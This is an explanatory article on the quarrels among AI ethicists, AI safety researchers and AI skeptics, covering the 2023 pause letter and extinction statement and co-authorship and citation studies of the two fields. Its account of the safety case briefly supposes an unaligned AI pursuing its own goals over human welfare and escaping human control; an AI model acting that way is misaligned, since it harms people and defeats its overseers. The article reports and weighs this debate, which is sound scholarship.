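# Mutual distrust between AI skeptics, AI ethicists and AI safety researchers

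## Who are the three communities, and how did they fall out?

Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry fall roughly into three communities. AI ethicists study and campaign against harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers try to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of human control as the systems grow more capable. AI skeptics hold that claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, are substantially exaggerated. The three often distrust one another as much as they distrust the companies. The loudest quarrel, between ethicists and safety researchers, reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause their most advanced work, and some of the angriest replies came from people who had warned about AI for years.

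### What each community does

AI ethics starts with systems that people already use. Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use among its usual subjects. (Häggström is a Swedish mathematician whose AI work is mostly on safety, so his essay is a participant's account.) A typical ethics study documents how a system affects the people subjected to it. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found online ads hinting at a criminal record alongside names common among Black Americans. Emily Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, groups Sweeney's work with later studies of search engines that returned pornography for "Black girls" and of software that child welfare agencies use on families.

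AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024). Its best-known venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Ethicists mostly work at universities and at independent institutes such as AI Now, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). A few have worked at technology companies, some only briefly.

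AI safety researchers focus on more powerful future systems. Their central worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. As Häggström sets out the basic case, people can build a machine that far exceeds them in the mental skills needed to take over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless they align the machine's goals with human values, it may develop other goals and put those ahead of human welfare. Safety researchers use the word "alignment" for the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Häggström grants that nobody has proved the claim about goals, but he thinks the support for it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

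For years AI safety research relied largely on argument. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Scott Aaronson says this kept him away, because without experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, researchers had no way to learn that they were wrong. Aaronson is a quantum computing theorist who went on leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He changed his mind because language models allowed researchers to test safety measures on real systems. Much of the field's writing still appears outside journals. Häggström's bibliography includes books, preprints, and posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers debate one another. Safety researchers work at universities, at nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety, and at AI companies. Ethicists complain that talk of catastrophe helps those companies recruit.

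AI skepticism is a view about what AI can do, and it has no field of its own. Skeptics come from linguistics, cognitive science, computer science and journalism, and they publish in those fields' usual venues. They share a habit of asking whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Bender, for example, objects that companies infer a "capability" such as reasoning from scores on a finite set of test questions. A language model reproduces the patterns in which words occur, she argues, and the people testing it may be reading reasoning into the result. In her view, the claim of reasoning has no support until someone has a theory of how the system gets its answers.

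### People who belong to more than one

Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is both a skeptic and an ethicist. In her encyclopedia article, she first questions whether "artificial intelligence" names a coherent technology, then discusses the low pay of people who label data, racism in datasets, and officials who use software to avoid responsibility. She connects the doubts to the harms by arguing that the illusion of a thinking machine lets companies market their systems as near-solutions in one field after another, and that when an agency hands its decisions to such a system, it becomes harder to trace who is responsible for them.

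Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, combines the positions differently. In 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A year later he signed the call for a pause and urged a US Senate subcommittee to create a dedicated AI agency. Marcus considered these positions consistent, and they are, because unreliable software in wide use can be a reason for rules just as powerful software can. Skeptics also disagree about why the claims are wrong. Marcus wrote in 2015 that the brain is a biological computer, a line Bender quotes as an example of a metaphor that people have mistaken for a fact.

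Some writers also object to the names used for the communities. Many have called ethicists' concerns "near-term" and safety researchers' concerns "long-term". Häggström wants to drop both words, since many leading experts think the decisive breakthrough may come this decade. Bristow and colleagues add that "near-term" can make people who worry about discrimination sound short-sighted, and that discrimination will not go away soon. They also object to using "safety" only for extinction risk, because a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it singles out. And "ethics" is an odd label for only one side, since the other side draws on moral philosophy.

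### Effective altruism and longtermism

This moral philosophy comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It was a major early source of AI safety funding, and many safety researchers have a background in it. Longtermism, an offshoot, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The argument for it starts from the claim that a person who lives a thousand years from now matters as much as a person alive today. If humanity survives, there could be an enormous number of future people, and extinction would prevent all of their lives. So a small reduction in the risk of extinction may do more good than a large improvement in the present. Bristow and colleagues include only equal concern for future people in their glossary definition, but this conclusion also depends on how many future people there could be.

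Ethicists find the conclusion repellent. Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with six other ideologies under the name TESCREAL. In their reading, which Bender endorses, longtermists treat present suffering as insignificant compared with a far future filled with simulated people.

Häggström still considers the longtermist argument valid, but he is less keen to use it in public, because if AI may kill everyone now alive within years, people have reason enough to prevent that without considering distant generations. He suspects that the longtermist framing confuses listeners into thinking there is no hurry. This is a good reply for people who share his estimate of the danger, but a weaker one for those who think the chance of disaster in the coming decades is tiny, because a tiny chance becomes an overriding concern mainly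 when one counts future generations.

### Accelerationists

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few restrictions. Häggström's examples are the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Above all, they fear that excessive caution and regulation will slow or stop AI's benefits. They therefore disagree with ethicists and safety researchers, who want more rules, and with skeptics, who doubt that the benefits will arrive as advertised.

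Having a common opponent has not made the three communities allies. Häggström observes that people have proposed every possible pairing, and he sees ethics and safety as natural partners against accelerationism. Yet at a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential risk, LeCun argued the "no" side with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who called such risk "just science fiction". Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, argued the "yes" side.

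Other critics put safety researchers and accelerationists in the same camp. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation* treats effective altruism and accelerationism as twin ideologies. She argues that adherents of both assume a super-powerful AI will arrive soon, and that this assumption draws attention away from badly paid data work and biased software. Torres groups the two movements together because both have roots in the same futurist circles, and expects safety researchers to join the AI race as soon as they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström once thought this absurd. He now concedes that it has some merit, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorse safety ideals and race ahead anyway. He also recalls that, until about 2022, safety researchers avoided any talk of slowing AI down for fear of looking like Luddites.

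### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's exit from Google, 2020–2021

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell (not to be confused with Melanie Mitchell) led Google's ethical AI team. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper is about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. It covers the financial cost and environmental harm of ever larger models, the prejudice in text from the internet, and how easily readers mistake fluent output for understanding. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

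Gebru left Google at the start of December 2020. According to Fortune (2023), the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire her, though Google maintained that she had resigned. The press covered the story within days. Bender's page of media coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists an MIT Technology Review article from December 4, 2020 whose headline describes the paper as having forced Gebru out. The authors presented the paper at FAccT in March 2021.

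This dispute was between ethicists and an employer. Safety researchers were not a party to it, but it contributed to the falling-out because it left ethicists with a grievance. As Bristow and colleagues report it, companies punished some of the people who raised alarms about algorithmic harm, and often the same companies now spend heavily on the safety side's concerns, or at least claim to take them seriously. The paper also gave skeptics their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded in a 2022 tweet: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender read this as an attempt to defuse a description that undermined his claim to be building intelligence.

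### Gebru's essay and Aaronson's remark, late 2022

On November 14, 2022, Aaronson spoke to the effective altruism club at the University of Texas at Austin, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Effective altruists had been counting on money from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Aaronson told the students that he had once thought "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" meant nearly the same thing, but had since learned that they were two communities that "despise each other". He said, in what he called a radical oversimplification, that people in ethics worry mainly that current AI is racist or that greedy companies will misuse it, while people in alignment worry that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Each side could easily feel that the other was missing the point. He thought politics made the conflict worse, because the ethicists were almost all on the left and the alignment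 people were often centrists or libertarians. He wanted a single scientific field that covered every worry, from the most immediate to the most speculative.

Late that year, Gebru argued in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, that effective altruism had shaped the research agenda in a way that set off a race to build harmful AI systems. This is more serious than the charge of neglecting present harms, since it holds the people who warn of catastrophe partly responsible for the danger. Safety researchers called this line of criticism unfair. They and some outsiders replied, according to Bristow and colleagues, that Gebru and like-minded critics lump together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

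Aaronson had been in the field for five months when he used the word "despise". Häggström considers the quip exaggerated but, sadly, partly true. When he looked for examples, he found the hostility lopsided. Ethicists often told safety researchers to stop talking, but he found hardly any calls for ethicists to do the same. Beyond those, he found only "the occasional snide remark", such as a December 2020 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of AI safety. However, Häggström made no systematic count, and people can show contempt without demanding silence. Bristow and colleagues collected cases of safety advocates who dismissed ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" or a mere fight over status, and of others who gloated about their own press coverage.

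The two sides sometimes wanted the same thing despite their dislike for each other. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson (February 2023) wrote that the two camps agreed on almost nothing, yet seemed to be arriving at the same demand to keep generative AI out of public use and stop scaling it up. Five weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that made roughly half of that demand.

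### The pause letter, March 2023

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The institute also asked for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media, and public money for safety research. The dangers it listed ranged from propaganda and job losses to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. The press took up the letter a week after its date, and more than 31,000 people signed it.

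The institute cited a dozen works to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One was "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors do not believe that language models have such intelligence and said so within days.

Bender wrote on Twitter that the letter added to the hype around AI, as Fortune reported. Margaret Mitchell complained that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and that the institute had treated questionable ideas as given and told a story that suited its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

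On March 31 the four listed authors replied together through DAIR. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy it, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. In Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agree with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, and point out that they had proposed them in 2021, but they reject the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. Data & Society took their side in *AI Harms Are Already Here* and asked for regulation grounded in people's rights, starting from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

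The institute published its own answers the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It denied that it was indifferent to present harms, listed discrimination, labor and the environment among its concerns, and named laws and standards it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". On Mitchell's question, it suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation used to train a model. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about how near human-level AI was, but said it would keep assuming that such AI is possible and may come sooner than many people expect.

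The exchange got stuck on that last answer. The institute could easily add present harms to its list, and it did. It could not drop the premise of rapidly growing machine intelligence, because that was its only reason to single out models beyond GPT-4. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" objected to the premise itself. The two groups agreed on watermarks and on rules for AI companies in general, but they ended up on opposite sides of a letter about such rules.

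Optimists disliked the letter for different reasons. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, the AI educator Andrew Ng called the proposed pause ill-advised and complained that "doomsayers" had been better than optimists at framing AI progress.

### The Statement on AI Risk, May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories on May 30 included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader of Meta signed. In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the world had to address the immediate risks of misinformation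 and malicious use together with the danger of extinction.

The short text left out everything in the pause letter that ethicists had agreed with, including watermarking, auditing and liability, and three of its most prominent signatories were building the technology themselves. Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender responded with an opinion piece in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that had already happened, from wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography to wage theft by management software. They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios, and "AI doomers" of citing that work to support a fantasy. They were making the distraction claim, that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or political will away from present harms.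 It became the ethicists' standard reply in these months.

Meanwhile, in a newsletter published about a week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety had endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, an ethics organization. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, whether copyright infringement or help with a chemical weapon. Another would guarantee that a human could override an AI's decision. The center said it hoped to build a broad coalition. This was real agreement on policy, but few people outside the field read newsletters. The public saw the one-sentence statement about extinction, whose signers included Altman.

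### Was it a schism?

By the summer of 2023, journalists and commentators were describing a movement that had split in two. Bender objected that July in a post whose title calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical, arguing that ethics and safety had never been one community. The history of the two fields largely supports her view. Bristow and colleagues trace the ethics side to research on bias and the critical study of technology. They trace the safety side to mid-20th-century problems in control theory and to a later community that formed around existential risk. In many cases, the two had never engaged with each other in any depth. Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* describes ethics and alignment as two camps inside a single "AI-safety movement", which is the view Bender rejects.

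So "falling-out" is only loosely the right word. It may be more accurate to say that two communities with separate histories clashed when language models became the main subject of both and when reporters and legislators began to ask who spoke for the critics of AI. Bender would go further. Bristow and colleagues cite her post for the claim that the safety side's concerns are rooted in eugenics, and as an example of ethicists who find nothing of value in the safety side's work. Those claims need their own evidence, because communities with separate histories can still be right about some of the same things.

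Bender thinks the picture of warring camps exaggerates what the groups once had in common, while Bristow and colleagues think it exaggerates what now divides them. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes, and list questions on which a person's combination of answers may fit neither: whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether open-source models are dangerous, whether AI companies concentrate power in an antidemocratic way, and how much control individuals should have over AI. Other groups, such as security professionals, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries, do not fit the stereotypes at all. The division does not follow political lines either, since both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it.

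Bristow and colleagues accept that the differences are real. They think the deepest is over how likely people are to lose control of AI agents, because disputes about urgency, money and even good faith follow from it. The two sides also differ in values. The safety side tends to reason like utilitarians, who seek the greatest benefit for the greatest number, future people included, while the ethics side gives priority to those who are worst off. Bristow and colleagues also find it odd that ethicists, who work on social problems, think developers can do something about them, while safety researchers, who work on technical problems, doubt that developers will solve them, even though technical problems are easier to solve and within developers' reach.

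Bristow and colleagues take their reason for concern from political science. When people sort themselves into two blocs and adopt every opinion of their own bloc, each side loses the members who might have vouched for the other. Bristow and colleagues call such members "surprising validators" and ask readers to act as them. Examples would be an ethicist who admits that some of the recent excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher who criticizes colleagues for brushing off discrimination. They also recommend joint projects, institutions with separate teams for separate concerns, public input into how companies design AI, and empirical tests of disputed claims where possible. They acknowledge that some people reject bridge-building outright. They believe these people are a minority but cite no survey to show it.

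They drew heavily on news reports, blogs and social media posts, where angry people are easy to find. They also withheld some of their references because the subject was so sensitive in 2024, so readers must write to them for the sources behind some of the grievances. They concede that answers to their long list of questions may correlate with the divide between ethics and safety. Opinions can differ on many questions and still form two clusters, and quoting people can't establish whether they do without a count of who works with whom.

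## How separate are AI ethics and AI safety as research fields?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how often papers from one field discuss the other. Both pairs describe a wide gap and want the fields to work together more. The gap is real, but the headline figure, that 83% of collaborations stay inside one field, probably makes it look wider than it is.

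### Who writes papers with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and Emory University, started with the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general. The other three are FAccT, the similar conference AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

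The study searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Keywords alone were too loose a filter, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics in a test on hand-labeled papers. The study therefore used a language model to read the titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords in it by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of the author's papers together. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection and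 linked any two who had written one together.

They then measured homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group, and found that it was 83.1% overall. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

Some homophily arises by chance, since even people who pick partners at random will often pick one from their own group. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks that lack the pattern under test:

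- **Label shuffle:** they left every link in place and dealt out the safety and ethics labels at random, 1,000 times. If the real network is more divided than nearly all the shuffled ones, the labels have something to do with who works with whom.
- **Rewiring:** they kept each author's number of links but chose the partners at random. This tests whether the pattern could come merely from some authors having many more co-authors than others.

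The real network had significantly more homophily than either null model. The paper does not give the percentage for the shuffled network, but with two groups of similar size it should be about half.

They also measured how many steps of co-authorship separate safety authors from ethics authors. A co-author is one step away, a co-author's co-author is two, and so on. In 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author, the two could reach each other within five steps. With shuffled labels, the figure was 21.5%, so the division cut the number of reachable pairs by about a fifth.

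| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps (the middle column), an ethics author was less likely to reach another ethics author than to reach a safety author. Within seven steps, the connection rate for pairs from different fields was only one percentage point below the average for pairs from the same field, a difference that was not statistically significant. Part of the apparent divide between the fields arises because safety authors are well connected to one another and ethics authors are scattered.

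### What the 83% leaves out

Just over half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) were mixed by Roytburg and Miller's measure, meaning that their papers contained keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. Some of this overlap is noise. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a researcher who validates a measure of racial bias can be counted as mixed. But fewer than 10% of the papers were mixed, so many of these authors had probably written separate safety and ethics papers, which is evidence against two completely isolated communities.

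It also makes the 83.1% difficult to interpret. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one field, but among such people homophily would be 100% by definition. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, because that paper would have to be purely both. The cross-field links in the count must therefore involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned to one field or the other.

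Labeling people by their papers and linking them by the same papers creates a further problem. A shared paper counts toward both authors' labels, so co-authors will tend to match even if nobody prefers their own field. Suppose everyone writes three papers, a coin toss decides the field of each, and authors take the label of the majority. Two people who share one of their papers will then have the same label 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Shuffling the authors' labels removes this built-in similarity, so the real network can look more divided than the shuffled ones even when nobody prefers their own field. The comparison between 16.9% and 21.5% has the same weakness. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

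Roytburg and Miller built a second network that avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own words. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, compared with about half expected by chance. This is probably the best single figure in the study, but it shows only that people mostly stay with one subject, not that there is a schism.

### The people in the middle

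The shortest routes linking each safety author to each ethics author run through a small group: 58.0% of them pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, roughly 46 people. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the conversation between the fields is fragile and depends on a handful of individuals.

When the labels were shuffled, however, the same 1% still carried 52.9% of the routes. Almost any two halves of this network would depend on the same few people to connect them, because those people have written papers with nearly everyone. The excess over the shuffled figure is statistically significant, but it is small and gives little support for a theory.

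The evidence for fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller reported that connections between the fields fell away much faster than in the null models when they removed the best-connected authors, but their own table shows a smaller drop in the real network than in either null model. After they removed 200 authors, the share of routes that ran through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% after rewiring.

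Brokers are also common within a single field. In a LessWrong post, *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the researchers behind 200 AI safety papers and found that a small group with several affiliations connected that network too. Many of them had moved between universities and companies mid-career.

The "safety" papers in Roytburg and Miller's network can also come from researchers who give no thought to human extinction. The language model that filtered the papers looked for work on making advanced AI systems robust and well-behaved, and its instructions gave the example of a method that makes a chatbot less likely to produce harmful content. Much of the writing by people who do worry about extinction appears on blogs and in preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out. Their network may therefore largely reflect a division between technical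 and social research, which would exist even without disputes over existential risk.

In their conclusion, Roytburg and Miller claim that the split has fractured AI governance. They cite the International AI Safety Report, which they think neglects bias and fairness, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which does not deal with catastrophic risk. Those descriptions may be fair, but the data consist of conference papers and their authors, and don't test whether co-authorship affects policy. The data also don't test their suggestion that the barriers are more social than intellectual. The claims remain in the published version, which appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a body that exists partly to bring the fields together.

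### How often papers discuss the other field

Researchers who don't work together may still read one another's work, so Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also at Carnegie Mellon, examined what the papers contain. The current version of their study, first published in March 2026, covers 3,555 papers. For ethics, they used the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined papers from an earlier review with others they collected from individual researchers and 35 labs. The labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as well as nonprofits.

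Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. One score, engagement, measures how directly the paper addresses the other field as a field. A paper scores 1 if it never does so, 2 if it mentions the other field in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major theme, and 4 if they are the main topic. Writing about the other field's topics isn't enough, so an ethics paper about alignment still scores 1 unless it discusses what safety researchers think or how the two fields relate.

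The other score measures integration, meaning how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field's way of thinking or treats the other field only as an opponent, 2 if it places topics from both fields side by side, 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint method, problem or proposal.

The two scores together give four modes of engagement:

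- **Disengagement** (low on both): the paper has little or nothing to say about the other field.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence** (low engagement, high integration): the paper covers concerns from both fields but avoids the disagreements between them.
- **Radical confrontation** (high engagement, low integration): the paper discusses the other field at length and rejects it.
- **Critical bridging** (high on both): the paper faces the disagreements and looks for common ground.

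Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The remaining 163 divide as follows.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Ethicists ignore the safety literature more than safety researchers ignore the ethics literature, although the common complaint is about safety researchers.

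"Disengagement" is a loaded name for what the scores measure, though. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but a paper can also score low because those tensions are irrelevant to its topic. A paper on measuring bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence, nor does one on how a network stores facts need to discuss loans. The study doesn't examine how often papers in other neighboring fields discuss each other, so 95% may be normal.

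The two fields' subjects overlap more than their silence about each other suggests. In a separate analysis, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in each paper into categories they had drawn up for each field. Even among disengaged papers, 28% of the categories assigned to safety papers came from the ethics list, and 17% of those assigned to ethics papers came from the safety list. Both fields work on explaining what AI systems do, for example, but ethicists tend to ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers want to understand and control the mechanism inside the model. The two fields' titles and abstracts have also grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics, though some of the similarity may only be due to researchers now using the same AI tools to write.

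### Who confronts whom?

Confrontation is rare in both fields, but about four times as common in ethics papers (1.48%) as in safety papers (0.34%). Among papers that engage with the other field in any of the three ways, more than a third of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with about one in fifteen of the safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that the complaints are one-sided.

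It is weak support because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the two collections differently. FAccT and AIES publish essays and social criticism alongside technical work, so ethicists can air grievances in the proceedings, while safety researchers are more likely to post theirs on LessWrong, and the study excludes blog posts. The difference may reflect where each community argues.

"Radical confrontation" is also a broad category. The AI model was instructed to rate a paper low on integration if it takes up the other field's concerns but dismisses that field's approach to them. A patient, well-argued critique could therefore fall into the same category as a polemic, so 32 is probably an overcount of hostile papers.

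People checked the scores for 272 papers. Their agreement with one another was modest before they reconciled their judgments. The final figures on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, were 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. That is acceptable for such a subjective judgment, but small errors could still distort the smallest categories. If the model misclassified just 1% of the disengaged papers, that would be about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation category. The 95% figure would hardly change, but the balance among the other modes could change a lot.

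### What the engaged papers agree on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh again used an AI model to code the positions taken in the 163 engaged papers, and nobody checked this coding independently. Across 1,254 coded positions on particular risks and remedies, the papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71% of cases, added conditions in 26%, and rejected it outright in only 1.4%. Papers that confront the other field discuss much the same themes as those that seek common ground. For example, about 44% of each group discuss how to think about catastrophe and who gets to frame it.

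The most common theme is doubt about what evaluations can establish, which appears in about three quarters of the engaged papers in each field. Ethics researchers object that many benchmarks come with no definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may be detecting something else, such as whether the sentence contains "not". These worries are of the same kind, and close to the skeptics' standard question about AI tests. Yet the theme is most common in papers that avoid discussing the other field's positions, so the two sides often make the point separately.

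The first of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's five proposals for bridging the fields is therefore a joint account of what evaluations can prove. They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another, since methods that reduce toxic speech can bias a model against marginalized groups. Another proposal is technical work on openly released models that addresses both the danger of misuse and the question of who controls AI. They also recommend research on what happens when many AI systems interact, which only six of the engaged papers touch on.

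Their last proposal is to connect public oversight with the problem of companies racing one another. Oversight is a traditional concern of ethicists, but it comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that practice critical bridging and in just one of the 21 ethics papers that do.

### Hostility or indifference?

In the research literature, AI ethics and AI safety researchers are mostly indifferent to each other's field. Fewer than one paper in a hundred attacks the other field, even when "attack" is defined broadly, and half of the authors with more than one paper have used the vocabulary of both. The two groups look like specialists who attend different conferences and seldom need one another's results.

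*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. It grouped them by kind of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) instead of by camp, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. Interviewees attributed the separation between the fields less to disagreement than to not knowing the right people. One philosophically minded participant, for instance, had trouble finding experts in human-centered AI.

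Money and research methods also keep researchers in their own fields, even when they don't dislike each other. One interviewee put the cost of a typical computational paper at under $1,000. Another had to abandon a roughly $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. A doctoral student described sneaking social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research, because the student's adviser cared about benchmarks.

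Still, Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of IASEAI's conference, and a researcher who despises the other camp is unlikely to go to an event devoted to uniting the two. Even there, one participant thought the attempts to bridge the two camps "didn't quite work this year", and complained of colleagues who instantly love or hate an unfamiliar approach.

The contempt Aaronson described may be real even if it doesn't show up in these numbers. Both studies of the literature leave out the magazine essays, open letters and tweets where the quarrels of 2022 and 2023 took place. A few dozen prominent people can give two fields a reputation for hating each other while thousands of their colleagues get on with their work. The numbers also don't measure how much those prominent people influence funders, reporters or legislators.

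Neither study treats skeptics as a separate group. Both sort papers into ethics and safety, so a paper by a linguist who doubts that language models can reason has to be placed in one of the two or left out. The closest measure is a category for hype and overpromising, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list among the ethics risks and applied to 40 papers. Researchers in both fields have doubts about what AI can do, but no one has yet mapped who shares them.

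## What do they dispute about what AI can do?

People who argue about AI often fail to separate five claims: that models do well on hard tests, that they understand what they write, that they will improve quickly, that they will transform the economy quickly, and that they could escape human control. A person can accept some of these and reject others. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called an AI-assisted proof "truly, genuinely amazing" and ended the same post by calling current AI too untrustworthy for many uses. In much of the quarrel over "hype", people answer one of the five claims with evidence about another.

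### Four positions

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna dispute all five. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for an assortment of technologies. They call language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and say that any meaning in the text comes from the reader. They expect employers to use these machines to make jobs worse, not to replace workers with something equally good. They argue that "boosters", who promise abundance, and "doomers", who warn of extinction, believe the same myth, that the machines are enormously powerful or soon will be.

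Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, concede much more. The two Princeton computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology in their sense can still be transformative. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which they find in both hopeful and fearful forecasts. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology.

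Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow because a technology has to pass through several stages, which Narayanan describes in slides on the essay. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the products on small jobs, and people and organizations rearrange their work around them only later. A test of the model measures progress only at the first stage. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag behind the technology by decades, because institutions and regulators limit its speed.

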